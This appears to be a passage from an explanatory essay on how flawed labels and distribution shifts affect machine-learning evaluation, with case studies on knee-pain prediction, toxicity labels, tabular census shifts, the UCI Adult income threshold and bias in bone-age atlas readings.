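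The training experiment is open to the same doubt. A network trained without Black patients can't learn that Black patients report more pain, so it may do worse because it lacks this shortcut rather than because it misses unfamiliar kinds of damage. 20% may therefore be a better cautious estimate than 43% of how much of the gap comes from the knee, and it is still more than twice the estimate based on the grade.

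Another way to remove differences between people is to compare the two knees of one person. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2018) did this in *Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis and Knee Pain* for 3,021 people in China, Japan, South Korea and the United States who had more pain in one knee than in the other. A person's mood, income and upbringing are the same for both knees, so they can't explain why one knee hurts more.

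Higher grades went with more pain in every population. The odds of frequent pain were 3.5 times as high in a grade 2 knee as in a grade 0 knee among Black Americans, and 3.7 times as high among white Americans. The grade is therefore a useful guide to pain in Black patients too. This doesn't contradict the 2021 study, which found no significant difference between racial groups in how strongly severity was related to pain. The grade can rank one person's knees correctly and still miss damage that is more common in one group.

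The same comparison would be a good test of the network. If its measure identifies the more painful of a person's two knees better than the grade does, that advantage can't come from inferring the person's race or income.

### Evidence from other patients

The 2021 researchers said their findings needed validation in independent populations. As one step towards this, they had trained the network on data from four of the study's five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, the network's measure accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. This is encouraging, but all five sites belonged to one research project.

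Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, studied 33,553 patients from another American health system. They used a computer to sort the 20,030 patients with suitable pain records into three groups by age, grade, pain and other illnesses. One group had severe pain, averaging about 8 out of 10, but only moderate grades. Black patients made up 54% of this group, compared with 29% and 31% of the other two groups.

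This confirms that many Black patients have more pain than expected from their grades, but it doesn't test the explanation. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues did not train a model to predict pain from X-rays, and the grades in their data came from a neural network, which may have learned to miss what the radiologists missed.

They also suggest that doctors might refer patients in the high-pain group for treatment of pain that arises in the nervous system, rather than repeatedly treating the joint. The 2021 researchers, by contrast, thought that some patients with severe pain and low grades might benefit from surgery. In their simulation, replacing the grade with the network's measure raised the proportion of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for knee replacement from 11% to 22%. Both recommendations are reasonable responses to the mismatch between pain and grade, and choosing between them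 requires knowing where the pain comes from.

The network's predictions are too weak to settle this for an individual patient, since they explained only 16% of the variation in pain (R² = 0.16). A measure this weak can still explain part of an average difference between large groups, because individual differences tend to cancel out, but a surgeon has to decide about one patient at a time. The grade predicts pain even less well (R² = 0.10), though surgeons have long experience of how patients with high grades fare after an operation.

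### When an outcome is a better standard

Health-care cost is an outcome too. It comes after the prediction, insurers record it carefully, and no annotator has to interpret it. It still made a bad label for need, so testing a label against "outcomes" is safe only if the outcome depends on the construct in the same way for everyone:

P(outcome | construct, group) = P(outcome | construct).

Cost fails this condition because equally ill patients receive different amounts of care. Arrests fail it if the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct. Reported pain may also fail it if the construct is knee damage. Wang and colleagues list genes, past experience, expectations, mood and culture among the things that affect how people respond to a painful stimulus.

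If the construct is pain, the patient's report has a much better claim to be the standard than the radiologist's grade. A radiologist may know more about the joint but can't overrule a patient who says it hurts. The Kellgren–Lawrence grade predicts pain poorly, so doctors shouldn't use it as though it also measured how much pain the joint can cause. It may still be good at describing arthritis on an X-ray, which is what it was designed to do.

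A decision about surgery needs both kinds of information, because an operation helps only if the patient is in pain and the pain comes from the joint. The most relevant outcome is therefore whether patients improve after surgery. Researchers could follow patients whose grades are low but for whom the network predicts pain from the X-ray, and compare those who have surgery with similar patients who don't. The 2021 researchers had no data on how using the network would affect patients.

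Treatment can also distort the outcome used as a label. A patient who takes strong painkillers may report little pain from a badly damaged knee, and in the 2021 data Black patients had about twice the odds of receiving opioids. Obermeyer and colleagues faced a similar problem, since the care programme might have improved the health of the patients with the highest scores. They ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

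For some labels, no later event can serve as a standard. To test toxicity labels, a platform could record whether people leave a discussion after reading a comment, but some people put up with abuse, and others leave because they are bored. Jacobs and Wallach call constructs such as fairness "essentially contested" because people hold different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what they mean. Toxicity seems to be contested in the same way. Evidence can show whether a label fits one of these ideas, but the choice between them depends on values, and Jacobs and Wallach want researchers to say which one they have chosen.

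## Did the inputs change, or the labelling rule?

Two platforms that define toxicity differently will label some of the same comments differently, so a model trained on one platform's labels will score lower when tested on the other's. The score may also drop because the second platform's users have different interests or slang. A better model could learn to handle the slang, but no single model can match both platforms' labels on a comment they label differently. Anyone trying to fix the model needs to know how much of the drop comes from each cause.

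### How far a new rule can move a score

Let g and h be two labelling rules for the same inputs, and let f be a model. Write err_g(f) for the share of inputs on which the model's answer differs from g's label, so that its accuracy under g is 1 − err_g(f). If the model disagrees with h on some input, then either the model disagrees with g there, or g disagrees with h. It follows that

err_h(f) ≤ err_g(f) + P(g ≠ h),

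where P(g ≠ h) is the share of inputs that the two rules label differently. The same argument works with g and h exchanged, and the two results together give the limit described earlier, with P(g ≠ h) in place of δ:

|err_h(f) − err_g(f)| ≤ P(g ≠ h).

Suppose rule g marks 100 of 1,000 comments as toxic, rule h marks 150, and 80 comments are on both lists. The rules differ on the 20 comments that only g marks and the 70 that only h marks. A model that reproduces g perfectly therefore has 91% accuracy under h, compared with 85% for a model that calls every comment harmless. It also misses 70 of the 150 comments that h marks as toxic.

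For a model that is 95% accurate under g, the score under h depends on where its 50 mistakes fall. If they are all among the 90 disputed comments, the model agrees with h on those 50 and is wrong under h only on the other 40. It then scores 96%, slightly better than under g, even though it was not trained on h. If its mistakes are all on undisputed comments, it is wrong under h on those 50 and on all 90 disputed ones, and scores 86%.

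Researchers can use a model's scores under two labelling rules to estimate how often the rules disagree, without comparing the labels one by one. Wherever the rules disagree, the model must disagree with at least one of them, so P(g ≠ h) ≤ err_g(f) + err_h(f). If a model scores 95% under one rule and 88% under another on the same comments, the rules differ on at least 7% and at most 17% of the comments.

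### When the inputs change as well

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, extended this reasoning to two domains that can differ in both inputs and labels. In the source domain S, where the model was trained, the inputs follow one distribution and the labels follow rule g. In the target domain T, where people use the model, the inputs follow another distribution and the labels follow rule h. Their first result is

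err_T(f) ≤ err_S(f) + d(S, T) + min{P_S(g ≠ h), P_T(g ≠ h)}.

The first term on the right is the model's error in the domain it was trained on. The second measures how far apart the two distributions of inputs are. The third is the share of inputs to which the two labelling rules give different labels, measured in whichever domain makes that share smaller.

Ben-David and colleagues expected the third term to be small in practice and concentrated on the second. Their opening example is a spam filter trained on some people's email and adapted for a new user. Each user receives different email, but the researchers assume that users generally agree about what is spam. That assumption seems safe for messages about fake lottery wins, but less so for a shop's weekly newsletter.

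The distance d(S, T) is hard to estimate from a limited sample, so they derived a second bound for models from a fixed class H, such as all linear classifiers. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, it is

err_T(f) ≤ err_S(f) + ½ d_H(S, T) + λ, where λ = min over f in H of [err_S(f) + err_T(f)].

Here d_H depends on how much the rate of disagreement between two models in the class can change from one domain to the other. Researchers can estimate it without labels, roughly by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier does badly, the source and target inputs are similar by this measure.

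The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class can achieve. When λ is large, no model in the class does well on both domains, and training on the source alone can't be expected to work. In the 1,000-comment example, λ is at least 9% for any class of models, because any model's two error rates add up to at least P(g ≠ h).

Unlike d_H, λ depends on the target's labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that a closely related term can't be estimated or controlled without target labels. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) says that λ is usually intractable to compute, and offers a bound that replaces it with the distance between the two labelling rules. It notes that, under this bound, similar inputs guarantee success only if the labelling rules are also close. Methods that make the features of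 two domains look alike therefore address only part of the problem.

### What WILDS left out

WILDS tends to include shifts with a small λ because its designers looked for "potential leverage", meaning something in the training data that could help a model learn to cope with the shift. The datasets they rejected are a better guide to what else can go wrong.

One rejected dataset concerns proteins that switch genes on and off by binding to DNA. A person's cells share the same DNA, but a protein may bind to a given stretch of it in one cell type and not in another, because its partner proteins differ. The same DNA sequence can therefore have different labels. Koh and colleagues trained models to predict binding from the sequence and from a measurement of how accessible the DNA was in each cell type. They scored the models by average precision, which is high when a model ranks bound sites above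 unbound ones.

For the protein JUND, models trained on several cell types scored 54.1 on those types and 42.9 on new ones. Models trained and tested on a single cell type averaged 62.4. One model could not fit all the cell types as well as separate models could, which is the pattern a large λ would produce. Koh and colleagues suspected that the network was too limited or that the inputs lacked some necessary information. JUND's partner proteins are an obvious candidate, since the inputs did not record them directly. The label's meaning, whether JUND was bound, is the same in every cell type.

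For a second protein, MAX, the raw drop in score is misleading. Models scored 68.3 on the cell types they had trained on and 45.0 on liver, a fall of 23.3 points. But models trained on liver itself reached only 57.6, so nearly half of the fall would have occurred without any shift. Koh and colleagues note that the liver data are of lower quality than much of the rest. They also found training unstable, which was another reason to leave the dataset out.

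They also thought medical concept drift was hard to include, whether it came from the changes in procedure mentioned earlier or from a new definition of a diagnosis.

Another rejected dataset covers New York's "stop-and-frisk" policy, under which police stopped pedestrians they suspected of carrying weapons. Koh and colleagues opposed the policy and used the data as an example of how biased policing affects a dataset. Officers found a weapon in 3.5% of 506,283 stops between 2009 and 2012. The researchers trained a model to predict whether officers would find a weapon from what they could observe beforehand, and set its threshold to flag 60% of armed pedestrians. Of the white pedestrians it flagged, 36.2% had a weapon, compared with 18.3% of Hispanic and 13.5% of Black pedestrians.

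A shortage of training data from the worst-served groups does not seem to explain the model's failure, because training only on those groups did not help. A model trained only on stops of Black pedestrians did no better, at 13.1%, but this is weak evidence because those stops already made up about 64% of the original training data. The result for the Bronx, the worst-served borough, is stronger evidence because the Bronx supplied only 29% of the data. Training on the Bronx alone changed the figure from 7.5% to 7.4%.

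Koh and colleagues conclude that the data are noisier for some groups, perhaps because of biased policing. If officers stopped Black people on weaker grounds, the reasons they wrote on the form would be less reliable predictors of who was armed. In that case the problem would lie in the inputs, and neither a more robust method nor a new labelling rule would fix it.

Inputs can also change a great deal without lowering accuracy much. Koh and colleagues trained a model on driving photographs from New York to detect nine kinds of object, including cars and pedestrians. It was 87.9% accurate on other New York photographs and 86.9% on photographs from California. They left this dataset out too, because the drop was small.

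### Why fitting both places doesn't prove a shared rule

On several WILDS datasets, a model trained on data from old and new places did well in both, so λ is small. But such a model may have learned a separate labelling rule for each place.

Imagine that the soil in satellite images of country A is always red and the soil in images of country B is always grey. A metal roof marks a rich household in A and a poor one in B. A network trained on both countries can learn that metal roofs on red soil mean wealth and metal roofs on grey soil mean poverty. More generally, if an input x reveals its domain d(x), the model

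f(x) = g_{d(x)}(x)

applies each domain's own rule and makes no mistakes in either, however much the rules conflict. In a strict sense there is no concept shift here, because no image occurs in both countries and P(y|x) never needs two values. But a model trained only in A will still misjudge the roofs in B.

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) study hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that affect both the inputs and the label. They prove that when a confounder's distribution differs between places, good prediction requires learning relations specific to each place as well as those that all places share. In their experiments, models that learned more of these specific relations also tended to be more accurate, both in the places they were trained on and in new ones. High accuracy across many places is therefore poor evidence that one rule connects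 inputs to labels everywhere.

Comparing domains also fails to reveal any error that the training and test labels share. If both sets of labels follow rule g but the correct labels follow t, a model that reproduces g exactly scores 100% in every domain but is wrong on a fraction P(g ≠ t) of the inputs. The health-care software described earlier, for example, showed almost no gap between Black and white patients when judged by cost.

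### Dividing a drop between inputs and labels

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduces DISDE, a method for working out how much of a drop in performance comes from each type of shift. Its main example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. The model was trained on data from West Virginia, and was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland.

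The method rests on the fact that P(y|x) can be compared only for inputs that occur in both places. Let P be the training distribution and Q the new one, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's error rates in each place on people with characteristics x. Cai and colleagues construct a shared distribution S, whose density is proportional to

p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

This is small wherever p(x) or q(x) is small, so S consists mostly of people who are common in both states. They then split the increase in error into three parts:

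E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

In an invented example, half the people in West Virginia are miners and half are nurses, while in Maryland half are nurses and half are civil servants. In West Virginia the model is wrong for 28% of miners and 32% of nurses, or 30% overall. In Maryland it is wrong for 36% of nurses and 42% of civil servants, or 39% overall. Only nurses occur in both states, so S contains only nurses. Of the nine-point increase, two points arise because nurses are harder to predict than West Virginians overall (32 − 30). Four arise because nurses are harder to predict in Maryland than in West Virginia (36 − 32), which is the Y|X part. The last three arise because Maryland has civil servants, who were absent from the model's training data (39 − 36).

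The likely repair depends on which part is large. If the first part is large, retraining with more weight on the West Virginians who resemble people in Maryland may be enough. If the Y|X part is large, researchers may need new labels from Maryland or another variable that explains the difference. If the third part is large, they should survey the groups that West Virginia lacks.

Real data have too many combinations of characteristics to list. Cai and colleagues therefore train a classifier to predict which state each person comes from, and give the most weight to people it can't place with confidence. If it could place everyone, the states would have no shared inputs to compare. Images from two countries could easily have this problem. For the WILDS land-use data, Cai and colleagues compared a network's learned features rather than the raw images. The result then depends on the features,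 because features that leave out something important can create an apparent Y|X shift that isn't in the images.

The middle term also measures the change in one model's error, not the change in P(y|x). If nurses with a certain profile have jobs 60% of the time in one state and 90% in the other, a model that always predicts "employed" for them will do better in the second state. Changes in P(y|x) that raise the error can cancel out changes that lower it, so a middle term of zero doesn't prove that P(y|x) is the same.

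### Shifts in tables of records

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied DISDE to five datasets of American census records, road accidents and taxi rides. They examined 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. Y|X shifts accounted for most of the fall in 80% of these pairs according to the paper's introduction, and in 87% according to its results section.

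They also selected seven examples that cover a range of shifts:

| What the model predicts | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to Y\|X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
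| Severity of a road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The last example is artificial. Liu and colleagues found few strong shifts in the inputs among the natural examples, so they created one by changing the mix of ages.

The taxi data show that differences in labelling rules between places can't explain all the results in the table. The labelling rule is the same in Bogotá as in New York, since thirty minutes is the same length of time in both. But a ride's recorded details relate differently to its duration in the two cities, presumably because of roads and traffic that the data don't describe. This Y|X shift accounts for all of the drop.

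Liu and colleagues tested this kind of explanation for Puerto Rico. They trained one model on Californians and one on Puerto Ricans, using the inputs common to both places, and looked for the people on whom the two models disagreed most. These were mainly college-educated people in fields such as management, finance and education. Such jobs require a lot of communication, and most Puerto Ricans mainly speak Spanish, so the researchers went back to the original census survey and added each person's proficiency in English. The drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

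This is good evidence that a missing variable can produce most of a Y|X shift, but weaker evidence that language is the cause. Incomes in Puerto Rico are low for many reasons, so a model that learned in California to predict lower incomes for people with little English might predict Puerto Ricans' incomes correctly by accident. The new variable made no significant difference when Liu and colleagues tested the Californian model in South Dakota.

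### Whether images are different

Liu and colleagues think Y|X shifts are less likely in images, unless labelling noise is severe, because people label an image by looking at it, and it usually contains most of what they need. Zeng, Liu and colleagues repeat the claim in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), pointing to the consistency of high-quality human labels. Their paper covers 2,550 source-and-target pairs of American states in each of three datasets. Both studies measured shifts only in tables, so the claim about images is plausible, but neither study tested it.

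The assumption that the inputs change while the labelling rule stays the same fits the lymph-node slides well, since a change of stain does not turn healthy tissue into a tumour. It is a poor fit for the poverty maps because their labels came from household surveys, and a picture of a roof leaves out a lot about the people living under it, as a census record does.

Liu and colleagues extend the claim to text, but it is harder to accept for toxicity. In the five-country study of hate speech, labels from Singapore and South Africa matched less often than those from random groups of annotators. A benchmark can easily hide such differences if one pool of annotators labels every comment. The labelling rule will then look stable across all the groups in the dataset, but it may not hold when people elsewhere judge the model's output.

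### How general the finding is

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025) expanded the tabular study to eight datasets and 172 pairs of distributions, and still found that Y|X shifts were the most common. It also compared 45 methods and found that those designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. Details such as the type of model mattered more than the size of the shift a method was designed to withstand. These results are what one would expect if many performance drops come from missing variables, because a training method cannot supply unrecorded information.

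*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* covers 15 tasks and treats almost every real shift as an unknown mixture of changes in the inputs, the frequency of the labels, and the probability of each label given the inputs, P(y|x). Accuracy on unshifted data and the change in label frequency together accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy on shifted data.

The two findings may partly describe the same shifts. A change in label frequency alters P(y|x), as in the flu example, so DISDE would count the resulting errors as a Y|X shift. Methods designed for changes in label frequency did not close the gaps in TableShift, but this doesn't rule out such changes as a cause. The benchmark provided no information about the target, so the methods couldn't use its label frequencies to correct their predictions.

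The choice of examples also matters. Liu and colleagues counted only drops of more than eight points, and smaller drops could have different causes. In TableShift, a model predicting income in an unfamiliar region of the United States lost only 1.25 points, far less than the Californian model lost in Puerto Rico.

Older benchmarks would have shown little of this. Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group in several popular datasets, such as white men, and tested them on the smallest, such as non-white women. They measured the extra error by

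err_Q(f_P) / min_f err_Q(f) − 1,

which compares a model trained on the large group with the best model for the small one. The extra error was small in all five datasets they tried, including the one that fairness researchers have used most.

### The $50,000 question

That dataset is UCI Adult, which contains 48,842 people from an American survey of March 1994. The task is to predict from facts such as age, education and occupation whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed 558 articles on fairness in machine learning and found that 118 used Adult, more than any other dataset. They criticise it and the other most popular datasets for being old and noisy and for having contrived tasks. Koh and colleagues also call Adult's task a "toy" problem.

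Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, identified a less obvious problem. In 1994 the median income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Someone who guessed that nobody earned over $50,000 would therefore be right more often about Black people and women than about people overall.

This makes models look unusually good for Black people and women if a researcher looks only at accuracy. A standard model was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women. But it beat the constant guess by about nine percentage points overall and by less than four for either group.

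Moving the cut-off changes the labelling rule but not the inputs, so the two-rule bound applies directly. For cut-offs of $26,000 and $50,000, P(g ≠ h) is the share of people with incomes between the two, which is 26%. A model that reproduces the $50,000 rule perfectly would therefore score only 74% under the $26,000 rule.

Ding and colleagues tested how the choice of income cut-off affects fairness research. They traced the dataset to its source, recovered the exact incomes, and built new versions with cut-offs from $6,000 to $70,000. They then tried three methods for achieving demographic parity, which requires a model to give the favourable prediction equally often to each group. Achieving parity reduced accuracy significantly more with cut-offs near $25,000 than near $50,000. As the cut-off rose, one method also did more harm to equal opportunity, which requires a model to correctly identify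 people who earn more than the cut-off equally often in each group. At high cut-offs, so few people earned enough that the methods were hard to compare. A researcher's conclusions about the trade-offs of fairness methods could therefore depend on a round number that somebody chose in the 1990s.

A labelling rule can also change in meaning while its wording stays the same. In a sample from 1994, about 24% of people earned more than $50,000. In a national sample of working people from 2018, about 37% did. The samples differ in other ways, but rising prices and wages would increase the share above $50,000, and a model trained on the 1994 data would underestimate how many people with a given job now pass the cut-off. If the label is supposed to identify people who are well off, keeping the cut-off at $50,000 changes the rule.

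Ding and colleagues created five replacement tasks from a much larger census survey, including income, employment and public health insurance. Each covers all 50 states and Puerto Rico for every year from 2014 to 2018, so researchers can test for shifts between places and years. The income task keeps the $50,000 cut-off so it can serve as a direct substitute, though other cut-offs are available. When Ding and colleagues trained a model in one state and tested it in another, accuracy and fairness could each improve or worsen. Liu and colleagues took most of their examples from these data.

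### Telling the explanations apart in a new case

Where people can judge the input directly, as with comments or photographs, the best test is to have the new inputs labelled twice, once by annotators from the old setting and once by local ones. Write S for the old inputs, T for the new ones, g for the old rule and h for the local rule. The whole increase in error is then

err_{T,h} − err_{S,g} = (err_{T,g} − err_{S,g}) + (err_{T,h} − err_{T,g}).

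The first bracket is the effect of new inputs under the old labelling rule, and the second is the effect of the new rule on those inputs. Suppose a toxicity model scores 95% on its original test set. On comments from another country, it scores 88% against labels from the original annotators and 80% against labels from local annotators. The new inputs account for seven points of the drop and the new rule for eight.

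Any two small groups of annotators will disagree to some extent, so researchers should also compare separate groups within each country. Annotators who misunderstand local slang will make mistakes that look like a difference in rules, so researchers should explain the slang and ask them again to see how much of the disagreement remains.

Nobody can tell a person's income or whether they repaid a loan by looking at the other columns in a table, so records need different tests. The simplest is to read the official definitions. For example, Reddy and colleagues mention that American states have their own eligibility rules for food stamps, so identical households may get different answers. The next step is to add variables that might be missing, as Liu and colleagues did with English. If this closes the gap in several places and not just one, the labelling rule is probably the same.

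Training a model only on data from the new place also helps. If it does no better than the old model, as in the Bronx, the most likely explanation is that the new data are noisy or leave out something important. If it does much better, researchers can train another model on both places and tell it which place each example comes from. If this model matches the local one and a model without that information does worse, the relation between inputs and labels differs between the places. The cause could still be a different labelling rule, a missing variable or uneven records. To check the records, researchers would have to verify a sample of labels independently.

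## Can a benchmark reveal a fault in its own reference values?

When a child seems to be growing too slowly or entering puberty too early, doctors often X-ray the left hand to estimate the child's "bone age". Most compare the X-ray with an atlas that William Greulich and Idell Pyle published in the 1950s. Developers train AI programs on such readings and then score the programs against other readings. If the atlas is wrong about today's children, these scores can't reveal it, because the training and test labels share the error. But researchers can test the atlas against children's actual ages, which they can calculate from dates of birth without using the atlas.

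### How a radiologist reads a bone age

The atlas grew out of a study in which researchers examined 999 children in Ohio every 3 to 12 months between 1931 and 1942. *Skeletal development of the hand and wrist* (Bunch, Altes and colleagues, 2017) reports that the study produced nearly 14,000 X-rays of left hands, from which Greulich and Pyle chose one to represent each age. The atlas has 31 of these standards for girls and 29 for boys. The standards came mostly from white, upper-middle-class children, according to *Agreement between three state-of-the-art deep learning bone age estimation models* (Somasundaram, Ayyala and colleagues, 2026).

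A radiologist usually starts with the standard for the child's sex and actual age, then looks at the ones on either side. The features compared include which wrist bones have appeared, their shape, and whether the growing ends of the bones have fused with the shafts. The age of the best match becomes the bone age, though a radiologist may choose a value between two standards. The radiologist reports advanced or delayed development if the bone age is more than two standard deviations from the child's actual age, using the standard deviation listed in the atlas for children of that age.

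Matching an X-ray to a standard takes judgement because the bones of one hand mature at different rates. The standard for three and a half years, for instance, includes a thumb bone typical of a three-year-old and a wrist bone typical of a child of four and a half. When Bunch and colleagues asked two experienced radiologists to reread 48 X-rays that they had first read at least a year earlier, the radiologists chose the same standard 85% of the time.

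A bone age of 120 months means that a hand looks about as mature as the one Greulich and Pyle chose for ten-year-olds. That can be true of a child anywhere. But a doctor may be wrong to conclude that a ten-year-old with a bone age of eleven is ahead of what is normal today.

### From readings to benchmark labels

In 2017 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) ran a competition to automate these readings. *The RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Machine Learning Challenge* describes the dataset, which contains 14,236 hand X-rays. The organisers ranked entries by their average error in months,

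(1/n) Σᵢ |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ|,

where f(xᵢ) is the model's estimate for X-ray i and yᵢ is its atlas reading. The five best entries had average errors of 4.2 to 4.5 months. RSNA still offers the data for download, and developers have used them to train many later models.

*Deeplasia*, which presents a newer bone-age program, explains that the organisers made each of the 200 test labels a weighted average of six readings. But all the readings used the same atlas, so averaging them can't correct errors in the atlas. The score also doesn't use the child's true age.

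Adding the true ages would not have been enough to test the atlas, because doctors mostly order bone-age X-rays for children whose growth worries them, and many of these children really do have delayed bones. The children in the test set were 11.3 years old on average, and their bone ages averaged 11.0. That gap could come from delayed bones or from an atlas that slightly underestimates age. A fair test needs healthy children who had a hand X-ray for some other reason.

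### Three models tested against true age

Somasundaram and colleagues found such children among patients who had hurt a hand. They collected X-rays of 7,189 children aged 2 to 18, taken at Cincinnati Children's Hospital between November 2010 and October 2020, and kept only those that radiologists had reported as entirely normal. They then ran three models trained on the RSNA data: one from Stanford, one from their own hospital and one called MedImageInsight. On the RSNA test set, the models' average errors were 4.6, 4.7 and 6.2 months.

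The table below gives each model's mean bias, the average of its estimate minus the reference value. A positive number means the model's age estimates for the children were, on average, higher than the reference values.

| Reference and group | Children | Stanford (months) | Cincinnati (months) | MedImageInsight (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas readings, RSNA test set | 200 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 3.7 |
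| True age, all children | 7,189 | 7.03 | 3.20 | 4.60 |
| True age, girls | 3,669 | 5.52 | 1.00 | 4.76 |
| True age, boys | 3,520 | 8.60 | 5.48 | 4.43 |
| True age, Black | 1,594 | 9.33 | 5.33 | 6.20 |
| True age, white | 5,182 | 6.22 | 2.42 | 3.97 |
| True age, Hispanic | 216 | 11.81 | 8.24 | 10.17 |
| True age, non-Hispanic | 6,933 | 6.89 | 3.05 | 4.43 |

All three models overestimated age in every group. The Stanford model, which had almost no bias on the benchmark, had the largest bias when measured against true age. Most of the overestimates were smaller for older children. That may be partly because no model gave an estimate above 18 years, which left little room to overestimate the oldest teenagers.

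### Why an average can test the standard

Healthy children mature at different speeds, so a gap between one child's bone age and true age doesn't show that the reading is wrong. For the Cincinnati model, about 95% of the gaps lay between 24 months too young and 30 months too old. But if the atlas shows what is typical of healthy children now, fast and slow developers should balance out at every age. With B for the atlas reading and c for true age,

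E[B | c] = c.

The Cincinnati model's gaps averaged 3.2 months, which is too far from zero to be due to chance. Their standard deviation was about 14 months, so the standard error of the average is 14/√7,189, or less than 0.2 months.

A shift of a few months can matter to a doctor who uses a cut-off. Suppose the gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 14 months. If they average zero, about 2.3% of healthy children will be more than two standard deviations ahead, and another 2.3% will be that far behind. If every reading rises by seven months, which is the Stanford model's bias, about 6.7% will look advanced and 0.6% delayed. Some healthy children will then have unnecessary tests, and some with slow growth will look normal.

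The harder question is how much of the bias belongs to the atlas, because Somasundaram and colleagues used models and not radiologists to read the Cincinnati X-rays. Each gap has two parts:

model − true age = (model − atlas reading) + (atlas reading − true age).

Only the second part is evidence against the atlas. Somasundaram and colleagues argue that the first is small, since the models had little bias on the RSNA test set. Their argument is convincing for the Stanford model but not for MedImageInsight, whose bias of 3.7 months on the test set is most of the 4.6 months it showed in Cincinnati.

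If each model had the same bias in Cincinnati as on the test set, subtracting that bias would leave the error due to the atlas, which must be the same for all three. The subtraction gives 7.0, 2.3 and 0.9 months, so the bias of at least two models must have been different in Cincinnati. The study is good evidence that the atlas runs ahead of today's children, but poor evidence of how far. Having radiologists read a few hundred of the same X-rays against the atlas would have narrowed the range.

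The differences between groups are more reliable, because any bias that affects all children equally cancels out. The overestimate was 2.2 to 3.1 months larger for Black children than for white children, and 4.9 to 5.7 months larger for Hispanic children than for others. The models could still make the same errors on some groups' X-rays, since they all learned from the same labels.

### Limits of the Cincinnati study

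All the children came from one hospital, and children who injure their hands may differ from those who don't. Somasundaram and colleagues did not check medical records for hormone disorders or other conditions that affect bone age. But such conditions could have produced the overall result only if they were common and mostly sped up development.

They also suggest that the racial and ethnic differences may partly reflect the smaller numbers of Black and Hispanic children. A small sample makes an average less precise but doesn't push it upwards. For the 216 Hispanic children, the 95% confidence interval for the Cincinnati model's bias is 6.3 to 10.2 months, well above the 3.1 months for other children. A better reason for caution is that 216 patients in one city may not resemble Hispanic children elsewhere.

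The lack of data on body mass index is a more serious gap. *Bone age evaluation in an ethnically diverse cohort of children* studied children with an early rise in adrenal hormones and found that heavier children had more advanced bone ages. If weight explains much of the Cincinnati result, the atlas still fails to describe the average child, but doctors may not want to treat that average as a healthy norm.

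Earlier puberty is another likely cause. Somasundaram and colleagues cite a study of 71,341 American women and girls in which the average age at first menstruation fell from 12.5 years for those born in 1950–1969 to 11.9 for those born in 2000–2005. Their own data can't separate a change over time from a difference between populations.

### Testing the models against both standards

In *External Validation of Deeplasia for Automated Bone Age Assessment*, Pape, Pfäffle and colleagues (2026) compared five programs' bone-age estimates with the average of three experts' atlas readings for 306 children at a Leipzig hospital, and with the true ages of 1,653 other children there who had hurt a hand. The average error was 0.50 years against the atlas readings and 0.92 years against true age. The larger error isn't by itself evidence against the atlas, because individual children's bone ages would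 differ from their true ages under any standard.

The programs overestimated the ages of adolescent girls by about 11 months and of boys by about five. Yet among the 306 children, three of the programs tended to give older girls lower bone ages than the experts did. If they did the same for the injured girls, the experts' readings would have been even further above the girls' true ages, so the atlas is the more likely cause of the overestimates.

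The overestimate was larger for girls in Leipzig, but two of the three models in Cincinnati overestimated boys' ages more. Pape and colleagues did not record ethnicity, and nobody has explained the difference.

### When errors cancel out

Somasundaram and colleagues contrast their result with a South Korean study that, they report, found mean biases of only −0.02 and 0.14 months at two hospitals. That study, *Bone Age Assessment Using Artificial Intelligence in Korean Pediatric Population* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2023), compared a commercial program trained on atlas readings with a new model trained on the true ages of Korean children. A bias near zero would be unsurprising for the new model and would not be evidence for or against the atlas.

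An earlier version of the work, *A Deep Learning-Based Pediatric Bone Age Assessment in Korean Pediatric Population* (Kim, 2022), gives the atlas-trained program's mean bias separately for each hospital, 1.3 months at one and 0.04 at the other. With about 300 children at each, these averages have a margin of error of roughly 1.6 months, so the bias does seem to be smaller in Korea than in Cincinnati.

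But the atlas does not fit Korean children well. When Kim looked only at girls aged 2 to 14 and boys aged 2 to 16, the program made younger children too young and older ones too old. At the first hospital, the fitted line was roughly

bias in months = 0.15 × (age in months) − 15.

It underestimates by about six months at age five and overestimates by about eight months at thirteen. The two largely cancel in the overall average, which therefore depends on how many children of each age are in the sample. *Development of a New Korean Standard Bone Age Model* (Cheon, 2023), an editorial on the published study, describes the same reversal at about age eight.

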